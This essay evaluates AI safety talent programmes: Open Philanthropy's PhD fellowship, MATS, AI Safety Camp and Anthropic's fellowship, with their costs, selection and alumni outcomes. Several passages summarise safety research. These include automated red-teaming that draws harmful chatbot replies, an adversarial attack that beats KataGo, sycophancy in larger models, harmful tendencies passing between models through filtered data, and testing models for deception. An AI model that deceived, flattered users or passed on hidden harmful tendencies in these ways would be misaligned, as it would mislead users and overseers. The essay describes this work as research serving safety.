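By the end of 2022, at least eight of the 15 had left training, more than the length of a PhD would suggest. None of the eight had a job that was mainly safety research. The early date does not explain this, since they were already out of training, and the subject they worked on made more difference than the time they had.

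The length of the PhD mattered more for fellows who joined near the start of theirs. Janner was still a graduate student at Berkeley in the autumn of 2022, teaching undergraduates, and Karamcheti did not graduate until 2025. AI had changed a lot since he applied. He took a job as a professor.

By December 2026 everyone in the count had finished training, but the strict total for safety had risen only to one. Kalluri might be added to one of the columns in the next two years, but the count has no fellows left who could finish late and go into alignment. Any large increase in the fellowship's total has to come from the other 26 fellows.

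Some of those 26 have also had little time. On the timetable above, Meena Jagadeesan, whom Open Philanthropy chose in her first year in 2021, would finish around 2026, and Qian Huang, a first-year student in 2022, around 2027. The last class, which had the strongest interest in alignment, also has the most people who may only now be finishing their PhDs.

### Judging the totals by two standards

Open Philanthropy's standard was improving the outcome of progress in AI, and it left fellows to judge how to do that, so a job title can't show whether a fellow met the standard. Someone at OpenAI might think more capable reasoning systems will do great good, and someone at Cohere might think the same about cheaper language models for business.

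A rough substitute is to count the fellows who say, or whose employers say, that their work aims to make AI more reliable, easier to understand or better in its effects on society. Nine of the 15 qualify: Raghunathan, Fong, Berkenkamp, Ilyas, Liu, Adebayo, Kalluri, Karamcheti and Choi. On a generous reading, Maddison could be added for his plans in medicine. By this standard the fellowship did fairly well, and its early fellows mostly stayed close to the interests it chose them for.

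The stricter standard is that alignment, or safety research more broadly, became a fellow's main work. One of the 15 meets it, or five if borderline cases are included. At least four of all 41 fellows meet it, and the true number is probably higher. A funder that wanted more alignment researchers should not have been satisfied with the first two classes, though it had good reason to be pleased with their academic careers.

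Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an evaluation of the fellowship, and a search finds only the announcements of each class. It may have reviewed the fellowship privately, but outsiders can't tell which of the two standards it used or whether it would call the early classes a success.

### Fellows who became professors

Six of the 15, counting Ilyas, are now assistant professors and can supervise the next generation, as Dewey had hoped. That is a large share for a field where many PhD graduates go to companies. Three of the six are at Carnegie Mellon, and Liu is at Princeton, as is Fong.

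Only Maddison's page shows what this can lead to. He lists six former PhD students, some of whom he supervised jointly. Two of them, Choi and Daniel Johnson, work at Transluce. The other four went to Huawei, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, and the AI developers Magic AI and Thinking Machines. If Transluce counts as a safety organisation, he has helped to train two safety researchers, though he is not one himself.

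The other five started later. Raghunathan became a professor in 2022, Liu in 2024, Simchowitz in January 2025, and Karamcheti and Ilyas around then or later. A student who began a five-year PhD with Raghunathan in 2022 would finish in 2027. Liu's first students would finish in 2029 and Simchowitz's in 2030, unless they joined partway through their degrees. If these students take up alignment, they will spend much of their training in the years when the AI Futures Project expects AI systems to replace human AI researchers.

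## What the fellows produced and what the fellowship caused

Dewey expected much of the best alignment research to come from students who took up the subject early, and the work of a few fellows supports his view. Dan Hendrycks, Ethan Perez, Collin Burns and Adam Gleave each published influential safety research within two years of their awards. Aidan Gomez and Noam Brown became at least as well known for making AI more capable. These six are among the most successful of the 41 fellows, so they are better evidence of how early a student can contribute than of what a typical fellow produced.

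### Four safety researchers

Hendrycks was in the second year of a PhD at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy chose him in May 2020. In September he and six co-authors released *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU), a benchmark of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest version of GPT-3 got 44% of them right, compared with 25% for guessing. AI companies quoted MMLU scores for years when they released new models, so the benchmark helped people building more capable AI as well as people worried about it.

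Hendrycks finished his PhD in 2022 and co-founded the Center for AI Safety that year. In May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Perez, a PhD student at New York University, was in the same class. He also worked at DeepMind during his PhD, and in February 2022 he and his colleagues there published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Developers had mostly relied on people to think of questions that might provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. Perez's team used one language model to write the questions, put them to a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and found tens of thousands of offensive answers using a classifier.

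He joined Anthropic later that year. In December 2022 he and his colleagues there released 154 sets of test questions that language models had written. Larger models were more likely to repeat the user's opinions back, which researchers call sycophancy.

Burns had not yet started his PhD at Berkeley when he won the fellowship in 2021. In December 2022, during his second year, he and three co-authors published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when its answers are false. They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a small probe to turn that activity into two probabilities, p(yes) and p(no), by minimising

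(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Training uses no information about which answers are correct. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind later proved that features other than truth can satisfy the same conditions, so the probe may detect something else, such as the opinion of a character in the text.

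A year later Burns was at OpenAI, where he led *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with a team that included Leike. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To simulate this, the team trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. When training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the model that supplied the labels. The method worked much less well for training reward models, which companies use to shape how chatbots behave. With Burns, at least five fellows are known to have worked mainly on safety.

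Gleave co-founded FAR.AI in the summer of 2022, a few months after his award. In November he and his colleagues released a study of KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. They trained an opponent solely to exploit KataGo's mistakes. In the final version of the study, the opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it was not a good Go player. It led KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo reacted. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The result is a warning for alignment because it shows that a system can outperform everyone on ordinary tests and still fail badly against someone looking for its weaknesses.

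### Two fellows who made AI more capable

In July 2019, while Brown was still a PhD student, he and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, followed Libratus with Pluribus, which beat elite players at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. Its basic strategy took eight days to train on one server.

Both poker programs improved greatly when they could search through possible continuations before acting. At OpenAI, Brown worked on a similar idea for language models. He was one of many researchers behind o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI released in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

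Gomez did his most influential research before the fellowship. In 2017, as an intern at Google Brain, he co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. In 2024 his company, Cohere, released Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that businesses can use to answer questions from their own documents.

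| Fellow | Work | Date | Time since award | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | MMLU benchmark | September 2020 | 4 months | During PhD |
| Perez | Red teaming with language models | February 2022 | 21 months | During PhD |
| Perez | Tests written by language models | December 2022 | 31 months | After PhD |
| Burns | What a model represents as true | December 2022 | About 20 months | During PhD |
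| Burns | Weak supervision of strong models | December 2023 | About 32 months | Within five years of starting PhD |
| Gleave | Attack on KataGo | November 2022 | 7 months | Around end of PhD |
| Gomez | Cohere | 2019 | Less than a year | Paused PhD |
| Brown | Pluribus | July 2019 | 14 months | During PhD |
| Brown | o1 | September 2024 | 76 months | After PhD |

A funder who counted only work done after graduation would have missed much of this. But the fellows had trained for longer than the time since their awards suggests. Hendrycks published his first machine learning papers in 2016, four years before MMLU. Burns led an influential project less than two years after his award, but he had already co-authored MMLU before starting his PhD.

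### What they would probably have done anyway

Open Philanthropy chose students who were already succeeding, and many had other support. In its 2019 announcement, it mentioned that Lydia Liu held a Microsoft fellowship and had won a best paper award at a leading conference. Clare Lyle, from the 2020 class, was at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. Gomez worked part-time at Google Brain, and AI Grant, a private funding scheme, lists him among its fellows for a project on breaking ciphers with neural networks. Good American departments also usually pay the PhD students they admit, in return for teaching or work on a professor's project. Without the award, most fellows would probably have done the same PhD with other funding.

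The grant also can't be credited with much influence on the four safety researchers' choice of subject. Hendrycks was already working on safe AI, and Burns arrived at Berkeley intending to. Gleave had shown in 2019 that an opponent behaving almost at random could make a trained system fail. When he won the fellowship, according to Open Philanthropy, he was already testing whether superhuman systems had the same weakness, so the research that led to the KataGo result began before the award. Perez's case is less clear. His biography did not mention safety, but he planned to build systems that answer questions people cannot. That plan was close to a central problem in alignment, which is how to check answers that nobody can verify.

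The fellowship could still have helped them in other ways. Students who don't have to teach have more time for research, and those with their own funding may find it easier to turn down a supervisor's project. The award may also have led to later funding. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety about $5 million, more than 20 times the average cost of a fellow. If his fellowship made that grant more likely, its main effect came after his PhD, but Open Philanthropy might equally have found him through his papers.

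### Selection bias and how to measure the effect

Suppose 400 students apply for ten places, and the funder picks the ten with the strongest interest in safety. Six of them would have become safety researchers without the money, and the fellowship persuades one more. Of the 390 rejected applicants, 39 go into safety anyway. So 70% of the fellows end up working on safety, compared with 10% of the others. The fellowship caused only 10 of those 60 percentage points of difference, because it changed one career in ten. The other 50 points are selection bias, because the funder picked people who were already more likely to go into safety. An evaluator who simply compared the two groups could credit the fellowship with the whole difference.

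If the real fellowship also changed one career in ten, it added about four safety researchers for $8.7 million, or a little over $2 million each. Nobody knows whether one in ten is right, and the cost per added researcher depends almost entirely on that number.

A better comparison would use finalists who narrowly missed an award. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an essay by an evaluation specialist, recommends this for shorter training programmes. An evaluator can plot later careers against application scores and look for a jump at the cut-off. This method, called regression discontinuity, works when applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, and there is some evidence that they would be. The essay cites a senior researcher who compared early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The ratings typically rose or fell by more than a point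 on a ten-point scale, and one of the two researchers who did best was first rated "below average".

Open Philanthropy's classes were small, so even this comparison could detect only large effects. If 70% of the 41 fellows went into safety, compared with 60% of 41 near misses, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, as large as the difference itself. The difference would have to be roughly 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Still, such a study would be cheap if Open Philanthropy kept its scores, since most researchers' jobs and papers are public. It could also look for smaller changes, such as whether fellows started publishing on safety earlier.

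The essay also points out that a placement adds to the field only if an equally good person would not otherwise have filled the job. If Anthropic would have hired someone just as able as Perez, then he added much less by working there than his list of papers suggests. Near misses can't settle this, because the evaluator would have to ask employers whom else they could have hired. The problem applies less to Hendrycks and Gleave, because they created organisations instead of filling vacancies.

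### Evidence from the National Science Foundation

Economists and evaluators know much more about the US National Science Foundation's (NSF's) Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for three years of graduate study in science and engineering. The NSF gives honourable mentions, without money, to good applicants who just miss an award. It publishes their names, so researchers can compare them with the fellows.

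Le and Bartolone (2015), in *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)*, found that fellows reported about nine publications after graduate school, and people with honourable mentions about seven. Reviewers had rated many of the fellows more highly to begin with, so the fellowship may not explain the whole difference. Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, used the same survey but compared fellows and non-fellows only among applicants whom reviewers had put in the second-highest group, and adjusted for differences in background. Fellows were still more likely to complete a PhD within ten years, and they published more afterwards.

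When Bartolone and colleagues compared fellows with the matched applicants, they found that the fellowship had no effect on the time to a degree. Fellows who completed a PhD took 5.95 years on average, compared with 6.69 years for similar graduates nationally, and a funder could easily mistake this nine-month difference for an effect of the money. The finding matters for anyone who hopes that a generous stipend will help researchers finish sooner.

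Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, followed 3,678 students who had won awards or honourable mentions between 1995 and 2005. They matched the two groups on characteristics including field, earlier publications and type of university. In the matched sample, 87% of fellows and 82% of students with honourable mentions completed a PhD. After further adjustments, including for the quality of the graduate programme, the award raised the chance of finishing by only 2.5 percentage points. It raised the chance of a postdoctoral post by 5.7 points and had no detectable effect on whether a student's first job was tenure-track. Fellows' cumulative paper count, averaged over the following ten years, was about 0.6 higher.

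Among the most productive tenth of students, Graddy-Reed and colleagues found no increase in the number of papers and weak evidence of more citations. Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than one applicant in twenty, so its fellows were probably more like this group than like the average NSF fellow. The finding needs some caution because the researchers defined the top tenth by publications over the whole period, including the years after the award. If the money helped some students reach the top tenth, comparing only people who got there would hide part of its effect.

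Neither study directly tests what Open Philanthropy wanted, because the NSF was not trying to interest its fellows in a particular problem. The most relevant result may be that NSF fellows had more freedom to choose their own research projects, which a student who wants to move into alignment needs. The fellows also reported less training in research and teaching than the matched applicants. One fellow told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that the fellowship felt isolating because the fellows had no network. Open Philanthropy's gatherings might have prevented that, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

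Some of the benefit may have gone to students who never received a fellowship. University administrators told Bartolone and colleagues that NSF awards freed departmental money for other people. At Berkeley or Stanford, the Open Philanthropy award might likewise have allowed a professor to take on another student. The extra place would have been more useful to the field in groups such as Steinhardt's, because elsewhere the student might have had no interest in safety.

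### What people say brought them into the field

Open Philanthropy twice asked people about the influences on their careers. In late 2020 it surveyed about 200 people who were doing or considering work to improve the long-term future, including work on AI risk. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reported that respondents gave about 40% of the credit for their largest influences to organisations and about 30% to conversations with particular people. Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, so the fellowship had little chance of appearing among them. The respondents were also mainly success stories, because Open Philanthropy invited people it already thought promising.

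The 2023 survey is more useful. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives results for 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each listed up to four main influences on their career without prompting. University groups appeared on 25% of the lists and 80,000 Hours on 20%. Open Philanthropy itself appeared on 14 lists (4%), and some of those people may have meant a fellowship or another grant. The PhD fellowship does not appear by name among the common answers.

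The scheme had only 41 fellows, so it could never have appeared on many lists, and Bergal doesn't say how many of them took part. The answers still fit the fellows' histories. People usually credited something that introduced them to the problem or to others working on it, but a PhD fellowship reaches people after they have chosen research and often a subject too.

Bergal now works on the team that funds these earlier introductions. She left technical grantmaking partly because she thought that team's work was several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. Her personal judgement covered all the technical grants, so it doesn't evaluate the fellowship specifically. She also thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved a good deal since 2021.

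### The objection about capabilities

Critics can fairly ask why a funder worried about advanced AI paid people who were trying to build it faster. Open Philanthropy knew about their plans. Gomez hoped to scale up neural networks enormously. When Open Philanthropy announced the award to Cody Coleman, in the 2020 class, it wrote that he wanted to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. A year later it described Jared Quincy Davis as motivated by AI's potential to speed up technological progress. If faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, the fellowship may have contributed to the problem it was meant to address.

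Later grants drew the same complaint. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defun (2024) objected that Open Philanthropy was funding professors who developed AI agents. One grant gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a benchmark of how well language models do software engineering. Like MMLU, such a benchmark can serve as a warning about what AI can do and also as a target for developers.

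The fellowship's broad mandate allowed such plans. Open Philanthropy thought advanced AI would most likely improve human life greatly, despite the risks, and it wanted influence within mainstream AI. A fellowship limited to committed safety researchers would not have reached a future chief executive of Cohere or a leading researcher at OpenAI.

That defence depends on the fellows using their influence to make AI safer, and the evidence on Gomez is mixed. In October 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit, he told the Guardian that long-term threats to humanity deserved study but could distract politicians from more immediate harms. His position is reasonable and consistent with the humanist interests in his biography, but his priorities differed from those of the funder, which had created the fellowship because of the long-term threats.

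Open Philanthropy's best defence is that the money probably changed little. Gomez had helped invent the transformer two years before his award and left his PhD to start a company. Brown had already helped build Libratus and could easily have found a job in industry. Both would probably have done about as much to advance AI without a stipend. But the same argument applies to the safety researchers, because Hendrycks and Gleave were also established in their subjects before Open Philanthropy funded them. A funder can't use it to deny responsibility for Cohere and o1 and still take full credit for MMLU and the attack on KataGo.

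## Training programmes that take weeks or months

Open Philanthropy's fellowship mostly supported people already working towards a doctorate. Other organisations tried to get people into alignment research within weeks or months, starting with a small summer programme in 2015. The largest, MATS, began in late 2021 and has since taken more than 600 people.

### The first programmes

MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, announced a three-week summer fellows programme for July 2015. The organisers interviewed applicants and looked for mathematical ability, but set no formal entry requirements. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the next year's programme lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. They spent four days on a retreat, two on a course about MIRI's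 research agenda and three working together on research problems. They spent the last three days on activities such as forecasting practice and planning future research.

MIRI hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 group, and gave no figures for the other participants. The programme gave people a quick introduction to MIRI's mathematics and let MIRI see how they worked before offering anyone a job. Sixteen days were too few to replace a doctorate or do much to prepare for one.

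AI Safety Camp began because Linda Linsefors wanted people to do research with. Linsefors and her fellow organisers (2018) held the first camp in Gran Canaria in April 2018. They interviewed all 32 applicants, accepted 25 and hosted 21. The camp had no teachers. Participants proposed topics, formed five teams around the most popular ones, prepared online for about six weeks and worked together for ten days. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 a person. Within about a month, one team had won funding from Paul Christiano and at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came.

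AI Safety Camp later moved online and became part-time, so people could take part alongside a degree or job. It counted 251 participants in 74 teams over its first eight editions. Each project's leader now chooses the rest of the team.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, is the most careful attempt to measure what any of these programmes changed. Only 24 people answered Arb's survey, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from three editions of the camp. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published at least one piece afterwards, not counting their camp projects. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. It estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became safety researchers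 and would not have done so without the camp.

Arb Research divided the camp's proposed yearly budget by the number of researchers it added. With 100 participants, a $60,000 budget and a 5% success rate, each added researcher costs $12,000. With $300,000 and 10%, each costs $30,000. Arb put these two figures in its summary, but the other two combinations give $6,000 and $60,000, a much wider range. The estimate also excludes what others pay to finish the training. Arb's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp, Gavin Leech, had gone on to a PhD in AI at Bristol. Leech also co-founded Arb, which is another reason for some caution about the result.

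MIRI's retraining project was a more direct substitute for a doctorate. Open Philanthropy made a $150,000 grant for it in June 2018 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, 2018). MIRI planned to pay programmers and other technically skilled people who wanted to leave their jobs and prepare for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI expected the retraining to take three to six months per person.

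Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, described the early results of the retraining grants in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had met all three recipients through recruiting, and two had finished. Both had replicated several papers on reinforcement learning with neural networks, much as Daniel Ziegler had done before joining OpenAI. One then found a job in AI safety, while the other became a data scientist and hoped to move into safety later. Neither needed a PhD for their next job, but two people are too few to show how often retraining works.

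The internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, are closer to a first step towards a doctorate. Interns worked on a research project for 12 to 16 weeks and were paid $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 remotely (CHAI, 2023). Applicants sent a transcript with a letter or research proposal, took a programming test and then met possible mentors, who were PhD students and postdocs and made the final choice. Undergraduates, software engineers and people already doing a PhD could apply.

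According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author, which helps with PhD applications. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records an Open Philanthropy grant of $1,050,000 over two years for the internships. CHAI's 2023 announcement has no figures on what earlier interns did next, so it is unclear how many went on to a PhD.

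### How MATS works

MATS matches people who want to do safety research with mentors who already do it. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from nonprofits and from government. Most participants work in Berkeley or London, and a few work remotely.

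Getting in is now about as hard as winning one of Open Philanthropy's early fellowships. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in summer 2026, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis prepared to help improve the selection process. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. For experimental research, the largest stage of selection then used a score that a language model also helped to produce:

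score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution combines machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. Research in a field far from the mentor's counts for 60% of its normal value. The formula gives no credit for a degree, although people with graduate training have had more time to acquire the research skills that make up half the score. About 600 people passed this stage and applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

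The main MATS programme has lasted ten to twelve weeks. Participants usually agree an independent project with a mentor in the first few weeks (MATS, 2026). They write a research plan and finish by presenting a poster to other people in the field. Each has a research manager, who checks on progress, helps when a project stalls and advises on careers and publishing. Participants share an office, meals and housing.

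After the advertised 12-week fellowship, about three-quarters of MATS participants continue into an extension of six to twelve months. Their mentor must support them, and reviewers must approve their plan and poster. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time people spend in the programme. Someone who completes both parts has had nine to fifteen months of training.

Pay at MATS has gone up and down. MATS offered $4,800 a month in summer 2023. For the following winter, it cut the hourly rate from $40 to $30 after alumni said they would have come for less. The autumn 2026 programme paid $5,000 a month for ten weeks. For the winter programme starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, rising to $7,680 during the extension, plus housing, meals, travel and a budget for computing. MATS now runs three programmes a year instead of two.

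### What MATS reports about its alumni

In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 150 papers. About 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. By the autumn it counted 631 people and more than 215 publications. The share working in safety or security had fallen to 75%, while the share of founders was still 10%.

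The headcounts include recent participants, but the percentages leave them out, which is reasonable because they need time to find a job. Ryan Kidd, answering questions on behalf of MATS, said the 80% and 10% figures covered people who had finished before 2025. The newer 75% figure covers people who finished before 2026. Because the 80% and 75% figures cover different groups, the fall could mean that people have left the field, that newer participants have found it harder to get in, or both.

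MATS's definition of a founder has varied too. Kidd included people who had founded teams as well as organisations, while the later figure counts only co-founders of AI safety startups that are still active. Credit for such organisations is also hard to assign. The best-known example is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and believes Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without it, but he had also done a machine learning PhD. AI Safety Camp counts six of its own alumni at Apollo, including two co-founders, and one of the six credits the camp with getting him into the field. PhD programmes, MATS and AI Safety Camp can each claim some credit for Apollo, so adding up their successes would count it more than once.

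The publication total is about one paper for every three participants. The participants counted include people who had only just started, and some participants write up their results as blog posts or release software instead, which may be why the ratio sounds low for a research programme.

### Surveys of MATS alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or a related kind of safety research, and another 29% did alignment research independently. If none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, the share among all participants would be 36% instead of 78%. The true share is probably nearer 78%, since some people who didn't enjoy the programme also stay in the field, but the survey can't confirm this.

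At least 56 people from four MATS programmes were working on alignment by mid-2024, more than the total number of PhD fellows Open Philanthropy named in its five classes. Many of them were less established than the PhD fellows. More than a third of the 56 were working independently, often without a permanent job or steady funding.

Of those who answered, 68% had published alignment research since starting MATS. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Most respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But people find it hard to judge what they would have done otherwise, and "possibly" is a weak claim.

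According to a study of the 2024 MATS extension, 36 of 50 applicants were accepted to continue after the main programme, from April to July. About 75% published their results in some form, such as a paper, blog post or code. The study is inconsistent about the share with a peer-reviewed paper. One passage puts it at 57% of the whole group, and another at 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of the group.

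Five months later, only 18 of the 36 answered questions about their careers. Eleven worked full-time on safety, four did some safety-related work, and three had no job, which MATS called a partial failure of its support. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four had gone into a PhD.

Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join such a company, in a technical job outside safety. Participants worried that job advertisements asked for three to five years of engineering experience. A few months of training was enough for people to start doing research, but employers were slower to hire them than the programme's advertising might suggest.

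The most recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is the least reliable. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 106 of the 123 alumni who chose to answer. It describes the sample as heavily skewed towards successful people who are still in touch with MATS, and treats the results as an upper bound. Its figures on employers are also inconsistent, which makes them hard to use. In the latest group, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, while the written summary puts the share at safety organisations between 50% and more than 80%.

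The benefit MATS alumni named most often was better research or technical skills (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). According to the same analysis, alumni valued connections and a stronger CV more than the skills they gained, but on these numbers MATS seems to have helped people about equally by teaching them and by vouching for them.

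Nobody has yet measured how many of these careers MATS changed. Mentors rank their applicants and some people go on a waiting list, so MATS could compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, as recommended in the essay on talent programmes. With several hundred places a year, MATS could detect much smaller effects than a study of Open Philanthropy's fellows could.

### Alumni of nine fellowships

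In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay tried to follow people across programmes. He compiled 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job. The fellowships include MATS, which accounts for 218 of the profiles, and several programmes in AI policy and journalism. He found the participants on LinkedIn, so the dataset omits anyone who did not list the fellowship there.

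Clay found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, with some overlap. The true share is probably higher, because people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn. MATS tended to come after other fellowships, since 15.1% of its participants had already done one and 6.9% did one later.

He thought it inefficient that more than 10% of people went from one advanced fellowship to another. A grantmaker might reasonably worry about paying twice to train the same person. But a reader pointed out that some people may need three months to change careers and others six. The extra fellowship looks less wasteful when compared with a PhD, since two in a row take less than a year.

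Clay estimated that about 80% of the people in the dataset were working in AI safety, which is similar to MATS's own figure. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of safety work. Several readers were surprised that it was so high. The dataset includes people who were still in a fellowship. He separately estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

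The 80% figure covers a single point in time. Clay did not say how many were still in safety work one, two or three years after their fellowship, or how many would have entered the field without it. Retention matters a great deal for the comparison with a PhD, because if half the alumni of a three-month programme leave within two years, a funder has bought much less research than the first job placements suggest. Most of these programmes grew only recently, so few of their alumni finished three or more years ago.

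### Fellowships run by AI companies

Anthropic began a four-month fellowship in early 2025 and has since taken more than 200 people. Each fellow chooses a project proposed by Anthropic researchers and develops it with them. Applicants do not need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning.

The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists the American stipend as $3,850 a week. At that rate, a fellow earns in about ten weeks what Open Philanthropy paid its PhD fellows in a year. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for computing.

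More than 65% of the programme's fellows have published work from it. In one project, fellows studied subliminal learning. They made a language model express a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers showed the same preference, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. Harmful tendencies also passed between models this way, even when the data was carefully filtered. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. The result matters for alignment because companies often train new models on the output of older ones.

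More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows have joined the company to work full-time on safety, a move that the 2024 MATS group had struggled to make. A company fellowship makes it easier because supervisors can recommend fellows for jobs after watching them work for four months. The published figure doesn't include a comparison with rejected applicants, some of whom may have joined Anthropic anyway.

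People who worry about AI disagree over whether such a job is a good outcome. The Future of Life Institute discourages its PhD fellows from joining Anthropic. The organisers of AI Safety Camp think jobs at OpenAI do more harm than good, and have serious concerns about the other companies trying to build AGI. They would count many of the successful placements from Anthropic's programme against it.

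OpenAI's fellowship, a pilot announced in April 2026, is too new to have results. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows receive a mentor, computing resources and a monthly stipend of an unstated amount. OpenAI prioritises research ability over credentials and expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. Fellows can use OpenAI's models but not its internal systems.

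MIRI also returned to short programmes this year, but on a different subject, AI governance. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered eight weeks of mostly remote work, paid at $1,200 a week.

### Speed, cost and kind of researcher

The table compares the two largest short programmes with the PhD fellowship. The cost of MATS with an extension is roughly Kidd's figure for the first phase plus the stipends now offered for the extension, excluding the extra computing. The Anthropic figure covers only stipend and computing.

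| | Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | MATS, first phase | MATS with extension | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to five years | 12 weeks | 9 to 15 months | 4 months |
| Stipend per month | About $3,300 | $6,400 | $6,400, then $7,680 | About $16,700 |
| Cost per person | About $212,000 | About $41,000 | About $87,000 to $133,000 | About $125,000 |
| Who chooses the topic | The fellow | Participant and mentor | Increasingly the participant | Fellow, from mentors' proposals |

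Short programmes lead quickly to a first publication. Most participants in the 2024 MATS extension had published within a year of starting the programme. In the 2025 survey, 77% of respondents from the fourth to the seventh programmes had published since taking part, compared with 36% from the eighth, which had only just taken place. Even in a group of enthusiasts, many needed longer than the first 12 weeks, and participants in the extension said they had only begun to build momentum when the main programme ended.

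PhD fellows are hard to compare with participants in these shorter programmes, because some fellows, such as Dan Hendrycks, had published well before their awards. Someone with no research experience can produce a first paper sooner through an internship or MATS, and that paper may then help them get into a PhD.

With the extension included, a funder could train about two people through MATS for the price of one PhD fellow. Kidd put the price of each additional MATS participant at $40,800, about a fifth of the average for an Open Philanthropy fellow. His figure probably leaves out the extension, since six months of the current stipend alone would cost $46,080.

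A PhD also costs much less per month. Open Philanthropy paid a little over $4,000 a month per PhD student, excluding tuition. The first phase of MATS costs more than three times as much because it includes housing, food, computing and staff in two expensive cities. Universities give PhD students supervision and an office, and others pay for much of that. A funder who expects to need researchers for decades may prefer the lower monthly cost of a PhD, while one who expects AI to replace them by 2028 would gain little from funding the fourth and fifth years.

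The two routes also teach different things. Someone at MATS or Anthropic learns to use current models to carry out a project that an experienced researcher has helped to choose, which is good preparation for a job as a contributor. The extension allows more independence, though some participants found it isolating. A doctoral student has several years to find a question, fail and try another. A PhD is also the usual way to become a professor, as six of the 15 traced fellows did. Some alumni of short programmes already lead teams. Joseph Bloom, who took part in MATS in the winter of 2023–24, now heads model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute. People still disagree about whether short programmes can regularly train research leads.

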